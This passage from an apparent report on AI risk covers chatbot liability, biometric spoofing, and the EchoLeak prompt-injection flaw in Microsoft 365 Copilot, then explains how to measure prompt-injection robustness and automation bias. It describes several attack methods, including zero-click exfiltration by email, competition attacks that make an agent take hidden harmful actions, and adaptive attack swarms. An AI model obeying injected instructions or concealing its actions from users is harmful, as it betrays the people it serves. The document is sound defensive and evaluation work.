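The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as simply part of the airline's website, in a passage quoted in *Re: Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Low, 2024). It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

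Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling matters. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental milestone, since earlier law had dealt with automated tools that followed fixed programs. Hedley calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Other courts need not follow it, but a company takes a considerable risk if it assumes they will let it blame its software.

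Moffatt, who acted on the chatbot's wrong answer, was a customer, not an employee. Moffatt could have opened the link and noticed the contradiction, so this may have been over-reliance. However, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which in Canadian law requires reasonable reliance on the statement. A company therefore cannot expect customers to catch its chatbot's errors, even if the chatbot links to the correct information.

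As far as the published accounts indicate, the chatbot could not issue refunds, but its answer still created an obligation that cost the airline money. In the loss formula, L was tiny, but n could be large because a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question. If 500 travellers (an invented number) had received the answer and each had won the same damages, the total would have been about 325,000 Canadian dollars. The real number who received it is unknown, and most people would probably not take an airline to a tribunal over damages that small.

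Someone could also try to steer the conversation deliberately until the chatbot falsely promises a discount. That person would have a weaker claim than Moffatt, since it is hardly reasonable to rely on a promise obtained by a trick. The company would still need a record of the conversation to establish what had happened.

### Face recognition and the Chinese tax invoices

Criminals deceived a Chinese tax authority's face recognition system with manipulated personal information and high-definition photographs from an online black market, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. The government platform used the system to verify people's identities. The case is also relevant to companies, many of which use face recognition to verify customers who register online.

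The criminals altered the photographs so that the faces appeared to nod, blink and open their mouths. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* presumes that this was to pass a test for a live person. The altered images were adversarial inputs in the sense used here. A clerk at a counter would have easily caught the fraud because the person in the images would not have been there.

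ID Tech Wire's *Fraudsters Use Deepfake Biometrics to Hack China's Taxation System* reports that two men, Wu and Zhou, began a scheme in 2018 in which they used false identities to set up a shell company that issued fake tax invoices. Buyers of these invoices can claim tax reductions for purchases that never took place. In January 2021 the Shanghai authorities announced that they had prosecuted the two men. The account comes from the prosecutors through the Chinese press, so it does not include the platform operator's view of what failed.

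Two checks appear to have failed. The test for a live person accepted moving pictures, and for up to two years nobody stopped the shell company from issuing invoices for business it did not do. The second failure probably added more to the size of the fraud, because once the system had accepted a false identity, the criminals did not have to deceive it again for each invoice.

This makes L large in the loss formula, because one wrong decision about an identity led to many fake invoices. The invented company has the same weakness if it verifies suppliers only when they register. A criminal who registers as a new supplier and then sends 50 invoices of €1,900 each, all matching the register, could receive €95,000 after a single deception (these figures are again illustrative). The invoice model would detect nothing unusual unless it also compared the invoices with orders and deliveries.

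Accounts of the loss differ, and the highest are probably wrong. The South China Morning Post gives $76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices, while Biometric Update writes that the men allegedly "netted" that whole sum. The research organisation MITRE (2023), whose ATLAS database collects attacks on AI systems, mentions losses of over $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition. MITRE does not name the country, but the target and the amount match this case.

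The value of an invoice differs from the tax lost through it. If the buyers saved tax worth 10% of the invoices' value, for example, the state lost about $7.6 million. The criminals' income depended on what the buyers paid for the invoices. A company that cites the case to justify security spending would overstate the proven damage by quoting $77 million.

More recent evidence suggests that the weakness persisted after the fraud. In December 2025 MITRE published a case study on the kind of remote identity check that financial companies use for new customers. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that a team from the biometrics firm iProov passed such a check under a false identity, using widely available software. The team worked in a test environment, so there was no victim or loss. iProov also has a commercial interest in the problem, so a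 company has reason to test its own system before drawing conclusions about it.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a language-model assistant that can search a user's emails, files and chats. To answer a question, it selects material that seems relevant, gives it to the model with the question, and decides what appears in the answer. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim reported to Microsoft that an outsider could exploit this process with a single email.

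The attack, which Aim named EchoLeak, was an indirect prompt injection, in which instructions in the email could lead Copilot to collect confidential material and send it to the attacker. Security researchers call the flaw "zero-click" because the victim did not have to do anything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Fortune (2025) reports that the attack bypassed Copilot's protections for keeping each user's files private. Copilot already had legitimate access to the user's files, so a rule about who may open a file was of little help.

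No criminal is known to have exploited EchoLeak. Microsoft's disclosure said that nobody had used the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the company told Fortune that its customers were unaffected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded exploitation as "none" in June 2025, in an entry reproduced in GCVE's vulnerability database as *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). This means only that CISA knew of no exploitation. Microsoft is best placed to search for traces, but it also has an interest in finding none.

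The known loss is therefore zero, but this near miss could have been serious. SC Media gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact would be total. In the loss formula, p and L were high enough to worry about, and c was close to zero because the attack involved no decision by a person. The loss was zero because n, as far as anyone knows, was also zero.

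Microsoft finished the repair in May 2025, about four months after Aim's report. It protected every company that used the system, and customers did not have to install anything. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Gruss, an Aim executive, also said that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations more exposed. Customers that had never examined those settings were relying on Microsoft's choice.

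The repair closed one route but did not fix the general problem. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack as an extended variant of one that researchers had already found in a dozen products. He expects the same weakness in any system that can read private data, reads material from attackers, and can send data out. The invented company's invoice assistant would meet all three conditions if it could read the supplier register and answer suppliers' emails. Removing any one condition, for example by having a clerk send the emails, would block this kind of theft even if the model still followed the hidden instructions.

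### Comparing the failed checks

The two attacks got past safeguards the operators had built, while in the Uber and Air Canada cases there was apparently no check on the wrong output before it affected someone. A test that only simulates attacks could miss the second kind of failure, because there is no safeguard to defeat. For such cases, it would be more useful to trace one decision from the model's output to its effect and note who, if anyone, could have stopped it.

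In most of the cases, people outside the organisation reported the problem. Drivers complained about Uber, a customer questioned Air Canada's answer, and a security company wrote to Microsoft. Only Zillow appears to have found its errors in its own accounts, and by then it owned thousands of homes. An outside complaint may therefore be the first sign that a check has failed. A company that treats it as an isolated service problem loses the chance to look for similar errors.

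| Case | Missing or failed check | How it came to light | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018–2022 | No person reviewed a deactivation before it took effect, according to the Dutch authority | Complaints from 171 French drivers | Fine of €824,990,000, under appeal |
| Zillow, 2021 | Purchases ran ahead of any comparison between forecasts and resale prices; whether staff reviewed offers is unknown | The company's own revaluation of its homes | Write-down of about $304 million, with a further $240–265 million expected |
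| Air Canada, 2022 | Nobody made sure that the chatbot's answers matched the published policy | A customer's refund request and legal claim | 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages |
| Chinese tax platform, from 2018 | The test for a live person accepted altered photographs, and later invoices went unchallenged | A criminal investigation in Shanghai | Fake invoices worth about $76.2 million; the tax lost is unknown |
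| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Protections for private files did not stop the assistant from passing their content on | A report from security researchers | No known loss |

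## Testing how easily the model fails

In the loss formula, p is the chance that an attempt fools the model. A company can estimate p before launch instead of learning it from an incident. Its testers first list the inputs that outsiders can influence and decide what counts as a harmful outcome. They then test the model on ordinary variation and distribution shift, and then on deliberate attacks. They repeat these steps whenever the model or the workflow around it changes.

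### Inputs and harmful outcomes

A supplier of the invented company controls an invoice's visible text, any hidden text, the file name, the covering email and the name in the registration form. The supplier also controls its own website, which matters if the model looks it up, and its past invoices, which matter if the company retrains the model on them.

The harmful outcome should be an event that a program can check, such as "the payment system receives an order for an account that was not in the register this morning." This definition covers accidents as well as attacks, while "someone manipulates the model" is too vague to check. Whether a clerk would then stop the payment has to be measured separately, with people.

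The same attacks can appear more or less successful depending on how they are judged. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, counted 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised when a language model judged them, and 15.4% with a simpler rule-based check.

Testers also have to record whether the system still does its job. In *INFUSE*, only 8.4% of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but its score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. That drop benefits an attacker who wants to disrupt the accounts department rather than steal from it. A low attack success rate can also mean that the system hardly works. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the AI developer tests its own model and ten others, partly attributes one model's low rate to this.

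### Ordinary variation and shift

For a model that sorts or scores its inputs, testers often set aside a random sample of old cases. That flatters the model. If the test invoices come from the same months as the training invoices, the model has already seen other invoices from the same suppliers in the same layouts. It is better to train the model on January to September and test it on October to December. Suppose it catches 90% of the known fraud in a random sample but 80% in the later quarter. The lower number is the better forecast for January. (All figures for the invented company are illustrative.)

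The later quarter contains only about 60 fraudulent invoices, of which the model catches 48. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 68% and 88%, so a two-point difference between two vendors could easily be chance. Recent months also contain undiscovered fraud, which the test counts as legitimate payments.

A model's overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a subgroup. If the model is right on 98% of invoices from established suppliers and 78% of those from new ones, and new suppliers send 5% of the invoices, its overall accuracy is still 97%. A fraudster can exploit this weakness by posing as a new supplier. The testers should therefore report results separately for new suppliers, foreign-language invoices, scanned paper and amounts just under €2,000.

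They can also alter invoices for which they know the correct decision. Some changes should make no difference, such as a lower scan resolution, another date format or a total that moves to the second page. Others should change the decision, such as a new account number. A model can wrongly reject a genuine invoice because of its font, or approve a forged one because everything except the account number resembles earlier invoices.

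To estimate robustness against an attacker, testers should count a forged invoice as dangerous if any of their alterations gets it approved, since the fraudster needs only one that works. The average success rate per alteration can understate the danger. If testers try 20 alterations and each turns 2% of the forgeries from "refuse" into "pay", the average is 2%, but the share of dangerous forgeries can range from 2%, if the same ones get through every time, to 40%, if different ones get through each time.

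The result also depends on how hard the testers search. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly defeated published defences for image classifiers. Automated search using little compute did this far more reliably than any human could. Attack testing for a predictive model therefore consists largely of running a search program, and a vendor who only tried a few alterations by hand has not properly tested the model.

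The testers must also decide how much the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the model's internals, those who see its scores and those who see only its final output. A fraudster who learns only whether the company paid is in the last group. Security researchers still usually assume that the attacker knows the design, so that a defence can't pass the test just because the attacker doesn't know how it works.

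### Counting successful attacks on language models

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an injection that fails once may succeed the next time. Testers therefore measure success within k attempts, the chance that at least one of k tries works, along with the attack success rates per attempt and per scenario. A scenario is a task with a place for hidden instructions and a defined harmful action. If k is the total number of tries per scenario, success within k attempts equals the rate per scenario.

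*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition that shows how far these measures can diverge. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AI developers and government institutes from Britain and the United States. Competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

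In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task, and the participant could write one piece of the outside content the agent read. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker's message had to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

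Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but the model still failed in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%). Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often, in 8.5% of attempts, and it failed in all 37 scenarios.

The success rate depends on which attempts are counted and what qualifies as a success. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The overall success rate is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The rates are also lower because an attack had to stay hidden from the user to succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the checks on its reply. The 16% is the more relevant figure for a company that would lose the money whether or not the attack stayed hidden.

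Participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly steady pace. Many of these attacks also worked on more than one model. The researchers took the 44 collected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. One group of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker may therefore be able to find an attack that works on a company's model without having access to that model.

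Attacks that had beaten the weak open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A supplier can therefore get an excellent result for a strong model by testing it with attacks developed against a weak one.

### One attempt, fifteen attempts and whole scenarios

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, reports results for attacks from a later round of the competition. Gray Swan's set covers 28 new scenarios and contains 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked across several models. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

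If all attempts had the same chance p of success and did not affect each other, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

With k = 15, the formula gives about 3.0% for Opus 5 and 37.6% for Sol, well above the reported 2.0% and 20.0%. Rounding does not explain the difference, since the formula would give 2.2% for Opus 5 even if its true rate were 0.15%.

This is probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose a model is vulnerable in 20 of 100 scenarios, where each attempt has a 15.5% chance of success, and immune in the other 80. The average success rate per attempt is then 3.1%, matching Sol's. Fifteen attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success in a vulnerable scenario and no chance in an immune one, so the overall rate is 18.4%. Most of the extra attempts make no difference because they are made in scenarios where the model would have failed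 anyway or would never fail.

Other tests in the same document show this clustering directly. The table gives Anthropic's results for Opus 5 without added safeguards and with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it acts. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Type of work | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected if all attempts were equal and independent |
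|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

In the computer-use test, all 15 or so successes came from one of the 14 scenarios. The success rates per attempt for coding and computer use are almost equal, but the attacker succeeded at least once in a third of the coding scenarios.

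A buyer has to ask for both the success rate per attempt and the success rate within k attempts, because they measure different things. The rate per attempt, multiplied by the number of attempts, gives the expected number of successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 200 injected invoices reached the invented company and succeeded at the rates in the card, Opus 5 would make 0.4 wrong recommendations on average and Sol 6.2. The rate within k attempts gives the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds at least once. After that, he can repeat what worked, and the average no longer applies.

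Comparisons between models also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Sol was roughly 15 times as easy to fool as Opus 5 on one attempt, but 10 times as easy within 15 attempts. Neither ratio predicts what happens after 200 attempts.

### Safeguards around the model

The browser test used 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. One safeguard inspects incoming content for hidden instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both independently. This is plausible because they examine different things, but the test did not measure whether an attack that defeats one is more likely to defeat the other.

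Even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, up to about 2.3% of the scenarios the system will encounter could be vulnerable, at 95% confidence, if those tested were a random sample. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenarios. Dividing by the 1,290 attempts instead would give 0.2%, but that would be wrong because attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

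The safeguards were weaker in other tests. In coding tests, inspection of incoming content alone reduced successful attempts against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with a success from 13 to 4. For Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, successful attempts fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. The rise may be chance, but a supplier who published only the percentage of successful attempts could still report an improvement.

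### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date as soon as developers know it. An adaptive attacker tries a text, sees how the system responds, and revises the attempts that came closest to working. Nasr and colleagues used this approach against 12 published defences for language models. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

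Two of the defences relied on the wording of the model's instructions. One marked the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted content. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in a contest with over 500 participants also found hundreds of ways past them.

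This matters when a supplier offers a simple remedy. Reflection added a short policy to its agent's instructions to treat retrieved content as data and ignore any commands in it. On one of its two tests, the attack success rate against the model Inkling 1T fell from 43.4% to 1.1%. The policy takes almost no effort to add and is worth having. However, the test used one fixed attack, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that the results do not measure robustness to attackers who adapt.

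Newer models resist adaptive attackers better, but the lowest failure rate so far is still far from zero. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 AI agents that worked in teams, shared notes and had up to 320 tries per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacking agents had to make another agent take an action unrelated to its task, such as recording a user's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, failed in 13% of the scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% by the end. The corresponding rates for its predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, were 66% and 90%.

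The attacker's ability made a large difference. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Argon resisted the first 150 tries in every scenario. It failed in 13% of scenarios only when Argon itself was the attacker. A test result can therefore become outdated when better attacking models become available, even if the tested system hasn't changed.

The contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks is sharpest for three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In the two tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the fixed attack succeeded against them in 0.0% to 0.2% of episodes. In the study by Kurakin and colleagues, the adaptive attacker succeeded against each of them in 99% of scenarios. The studies differ in more than the attacker, because Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose mostly harmless actions so that a model could not resist the attack just by recognising something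 dangerous. Even so, a buyer who had seen only the fixed-attack results would have badly underestimated how easily these models fail.

### How far the good results go

It is reasonable to argue that prompt injection is becoming manageable. The share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail in less than 1% of cases when researchers reuse attacks from the Gray Swan competition. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that prevention is impossible in the general case but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". One of his readers disputed that it is impossible, but whoever is right, a company needs to know how its own system performs.

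The figures from the Opus 5 card are limited evidence of how easily the model fails, because Anthropic ran the tests and has an interest in the result. Outsiders did build the competition benchmark, however. The comparison with competitors also doesn't obviously favor Anthropic, which tested its own models without added safeguards, while competitors' models ran on public services that may have had some.

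OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests ranked the three variants of GPT-5.6 in opposite orders. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI measured average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Anthropic's card lists rates of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna within 15 attempts. The tests used different attacks, environments and measures, so both may be correct. A company choosing between the variants would learn little about its own workflow from either.

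The competition benchmark is also a fixed set of attacks that participants found before Opus 5 existed. Gray Swan gave developers the first competition's attacks on their own models to help them improve robustness. If it did the same with the later round, developers may have trained newer models on similar attacks. Those models would then be more robust to the attacks in the benchmark, but their scores would be weaker evidence of how well they resist new ones.

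Anthropic acknowledges the problem with fixed attacks, so it also runs adaptive tests. It adds that these tests give attackers advantages they usually lack. The test attacker practises directly on the scenarios and gets many attempts at each, whereas a real attacker does not know the target's set-up and risks detection with every try. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about the competition, where participants saw the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. They regard their rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks.

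This reply is strong for a company whose system nobody outside can observe, but weaker for the invented company, because a fraudster can probe its system with small invoices. Repeated attempts increase his risk of detection only if somebody looks for them. If the company bought a standard product, he may also be able to buy it and practise in private, where nobody sees his failures.

The adaptive tests were also, in one respect, easier to withstand than a real attack could be. For the coding test, the attacking program had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5. When Anthropic published the card, it was still preparing a programme to pay outsiders to attack the new model directly.

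Attacks' success rate can be much lower under conditions closer to a real product. In a separate comparison, Kurakin and colleagues left Google's safeguards on, gave a different attacker only 25 tries and used scenarios from an older benchmark. The attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios. In the main test, without the safeguards, the same model had failed in 99 of 100. Because several conditions changed at once, the difference can't be attributed to the safeguards alone, but it suggests that a company can't assume a published rate applies to its own system without testing that system.

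A company should use the published rates to compare products and plan for a higher p when the attacker is determined. A low p tends to delay a successful attack, but it does not justify giving the agent wider powers, since one success may be enough to do the damage.

### Testing the company's own workflow

The invented company can build a copy of its system with a fake supplier register and a payment connection that sends no money. Its testers can then write perhaps 30 scenarios based on their list of inputs, such as an invoice with hidden text or a supplier's email asking for new bank details. They should try each attack several times, because an injection that works once may fail the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, some failed.

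If no attack succeeds in the 30 scenarios, up to about 10% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Thirty scenarios are therefore enough to reject a bad system but too few to certify that a system is good. Successful attacks are more useful than the percentage because each identifies an input the company can remove or check.

The company should keep these attacks and run them again after every change, together with new ones, because a newer model can be less robust. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, 0.93% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 and 3.70% against the later Opus 5. The same setting can also make a model more robust in one use and less robust in another. With extended thinking, the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

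An agent also needs a new test when its instructions, its tools or the documents it reads change. It needs retesting as time passes, too, because the models used for attacks keep improving. Google describes a continuous process for its office software, in which specialised teams simulate attacks and the company catalogues new methods from inside and outside. A smaller company can't copy that, but it can set a date for the next test even if nothing has changed.

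### What to demand from a supplier

Before signing, the company should ask the supplier for the following in writing:

- The exact model version, settings and safeguards in the test, and any differences from the product on sale.
- The raw numbers of scenarios, attempts per scenario and successes. From these, the company can check the rates per attempt, within a stated number of attempts and per scenario.
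- The definition of success, who or what judged it, and whether an attack counted when the user could have noticed it.
- Who carried out the attacks, whether they adapted them to this version, how many tries they had and which attacking model they used.
- The share of ordinary tasks that the system completed, with and without attacks.
- For a predictive model, results on a later period than the training data, on the subgroups that matter to the buyer, and on altered inputs, counted by the worst alteration as well as the average.
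- Permission to attack a test copy of the company's own workflow, and notice before the supplier changes the model, so that the company can repeat the test first.

A supplier may reasonably refuse to share the attack texts, because others could reuse them. Gray Swan also withheld most of the successful ones. But the counts, definitions and test conditions give an attacker little help, and a single percentage without them is not enough to estimate p.

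## Measuring how far people accept wrong outputs

A company can estimate p in the loss formula by testing the model. To estimate the catch rate c, it has to show people wrong outputs and count how many they accept.

### Answers before and after the advice

In the standard method, a person first judges a case alone, then sees the AI's recommendation and either keeps or changes their answer. Researchers, who know the correct answer, record both answers and count the cases where the AI is right separately from those where it is wrong.

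*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used this method with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could revise their answer. The researchers count following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion, the tendency to dismiss an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement.

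A company can turn such counts into two rates:

over-reliance rate = right first answers changed to the AI's wrong answer ÷ all cases with a right first answer and a wrong AI

under-reliance rate = wrong first answers kept against the AI's right answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and a right AI

The over-reliance rate leaves out cases the person had already misjudged without help. This fits the definition of over-reliance, because someone who answered correctly alone has shown that a reasonable check would have exposed the AI's error.

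This test may understate over-reliance, because the clerk answers before seeing the AI's recommendation and may then defend that answer. In ordinary work he sees the recommendation immediately. A company can avoid this problem by giving the same cases to two groups, one with the AI and one without, but it then learns only how the groups differ on average, not which answers people changed.

Some answers are quantities, such as the value of a damage claim. For these, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

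weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If a clerk puts a claim at €1,000, sees the AI's figure of €2,000 and settles on €1,600, the weight is 0.6. A weight of 0 means the clerk ignored the advice, and 1 means he adopted it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of general practitioners who moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. A high weight is good when the advice is correct, so the company has to calculate the weight separately for wrong advice.

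### A test with 200 invoices

Suppose the invented company selects 200 difficult invoices from past years and works out the right decision for each. The AI is right on 180 and recommends paying the other 20, which are forgeries. The clerks judge every invoice twice, first without the AI's recommendation and then with it. The figures are illustrative.

| | Clerks right when working alone | Clerks right with the AI |
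|---|---|---|
| AI right (180 invoices) | 145 (80.6%) | 171 (95.0%) |
| AI wrong (20 invoices) | 15 (75.0%) | 6 (30.0%) |
| All 200 invoices | 160 (80.0%) | 177 (88.5%) |

With the AI, the clerks' overall accuracy rises from 80% to 88.5%, but on the invoices where the AI errs, it falls from 75% to 30%. A manager who saw only the overall figures would probably extend the system to more invoices. An attacker who has learned to fool the model produces only invoices on which it errs, so the clerks would catch just 30% of them, far fewer than they would without the AI.

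If the clerks changed their answers only to match the AI's, they gave up 9 of their 15 right answers when it was wrong, an over-reliance rate of 60%. Working alone, they had misjudged 35 of the invoices that the AI got right. They accepted its correction on 26 of these and kept their wrong answer on the other 9, an under-reliance rate of 26%.

The same behaviour can give very different rates, depending on which cases are counted. The clerks switched from right to wrong in 4.5% of all 200 cases, in 45% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and in 60% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they had first been right. They let through 70% of the wrong recommendations, counting the five forgeries they would have missed anyway. The loss formula should use the 70% figure, because the company loses the money whether or not the AI caused the clerk's mistake.

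Published rates differ in the same way. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. They report an automation bias rate of 7%, measured across all AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right. Some experts may also have changed their minds between sessions for reasons unrelated to the AI. Kahn and colleagues report that the general public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials. Those 1,592 trials apparently include all the easier rounds with AI advice, and about half of the advice was wrong. People therefore followed wrong advice roughly 18% of the time they received it.

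The table also shows how large an attack has to be before the AI does more harm than good. With the AI, people make 26 more right decisions on the 180 invoices that it judges correctly and 9 fewer on the 20 that it judges wrongly, a loss of 0.45 per wrong recommendation (9 ÷ 20). The gain disappears at about 58 wrong recommendations (26 ÷ 0.45), so 38 more successful forgeries would cancel it. If the company counts money instead of decisions, the AI may do more harm than good even without an attack, if paying a forgery costs more than 2.9 times as much as the average error that the AI prevents (26 ÷ 9).

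Twenty wrong recommendations are too few to estimate the catch rate reliably. If clerks catch six of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If they catch 30 of 100, the range narrows to 21–40%. The range would be wider if a few clerks made most of the catches.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians who received these errors scored 73.3% on a scale for diagnostic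 reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only correct advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points.

That score averages all six cases. If the errors did not lower scores in the three cases with correct advice, the loss in the other three averaged about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. Errors appeared in half of the recommendations, far more often than they would in a usable product, which may have made some physicians more cautious.

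*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants, who solved short puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The participants did not know that the researchers had set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong one to others, each with a short explanation. The researchers used an older model, but this matters little because they dictated its answers.

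People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when they did and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm than the 79.8% figure, because many people would have given the obvious wrong answer without any help.

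Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They measured people's answers but not how much thought went into them, so the term is partly an interpretation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as significant for anyone who manages people. That may be right, but the findings may apply less to accountants, who know more about invoices than most people know about logic puzzles and can lose their jobs over a mistake.

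In the best-known experiment with professionals, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

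Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, these differences combine the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. A more recent study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, reports that when doctors saw a wrong AI diagnosis, they gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%). When the AI's wrong diagnosis was hidden from them, they still gave the same one in 19 of 47 cases (40%). The difference could be chance. Without the unaided comparison, a researcher would have blamed over-reliance for many errors that doctors make anyway.

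### What raises acceptance

Inexperienced people accept more wrong advice. This was clear among the radiologists, and Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists depended less on the AI. But even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong, so a company still needs to measure how often its senior staff accept wrong outputs.

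The evidence on workload is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it did make the resulting errors larger. In the second experiment by Shaw and Nave, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate overall. Those who consulted the chatbot under this limit followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3%) as people with unlimited time did (74.6%).

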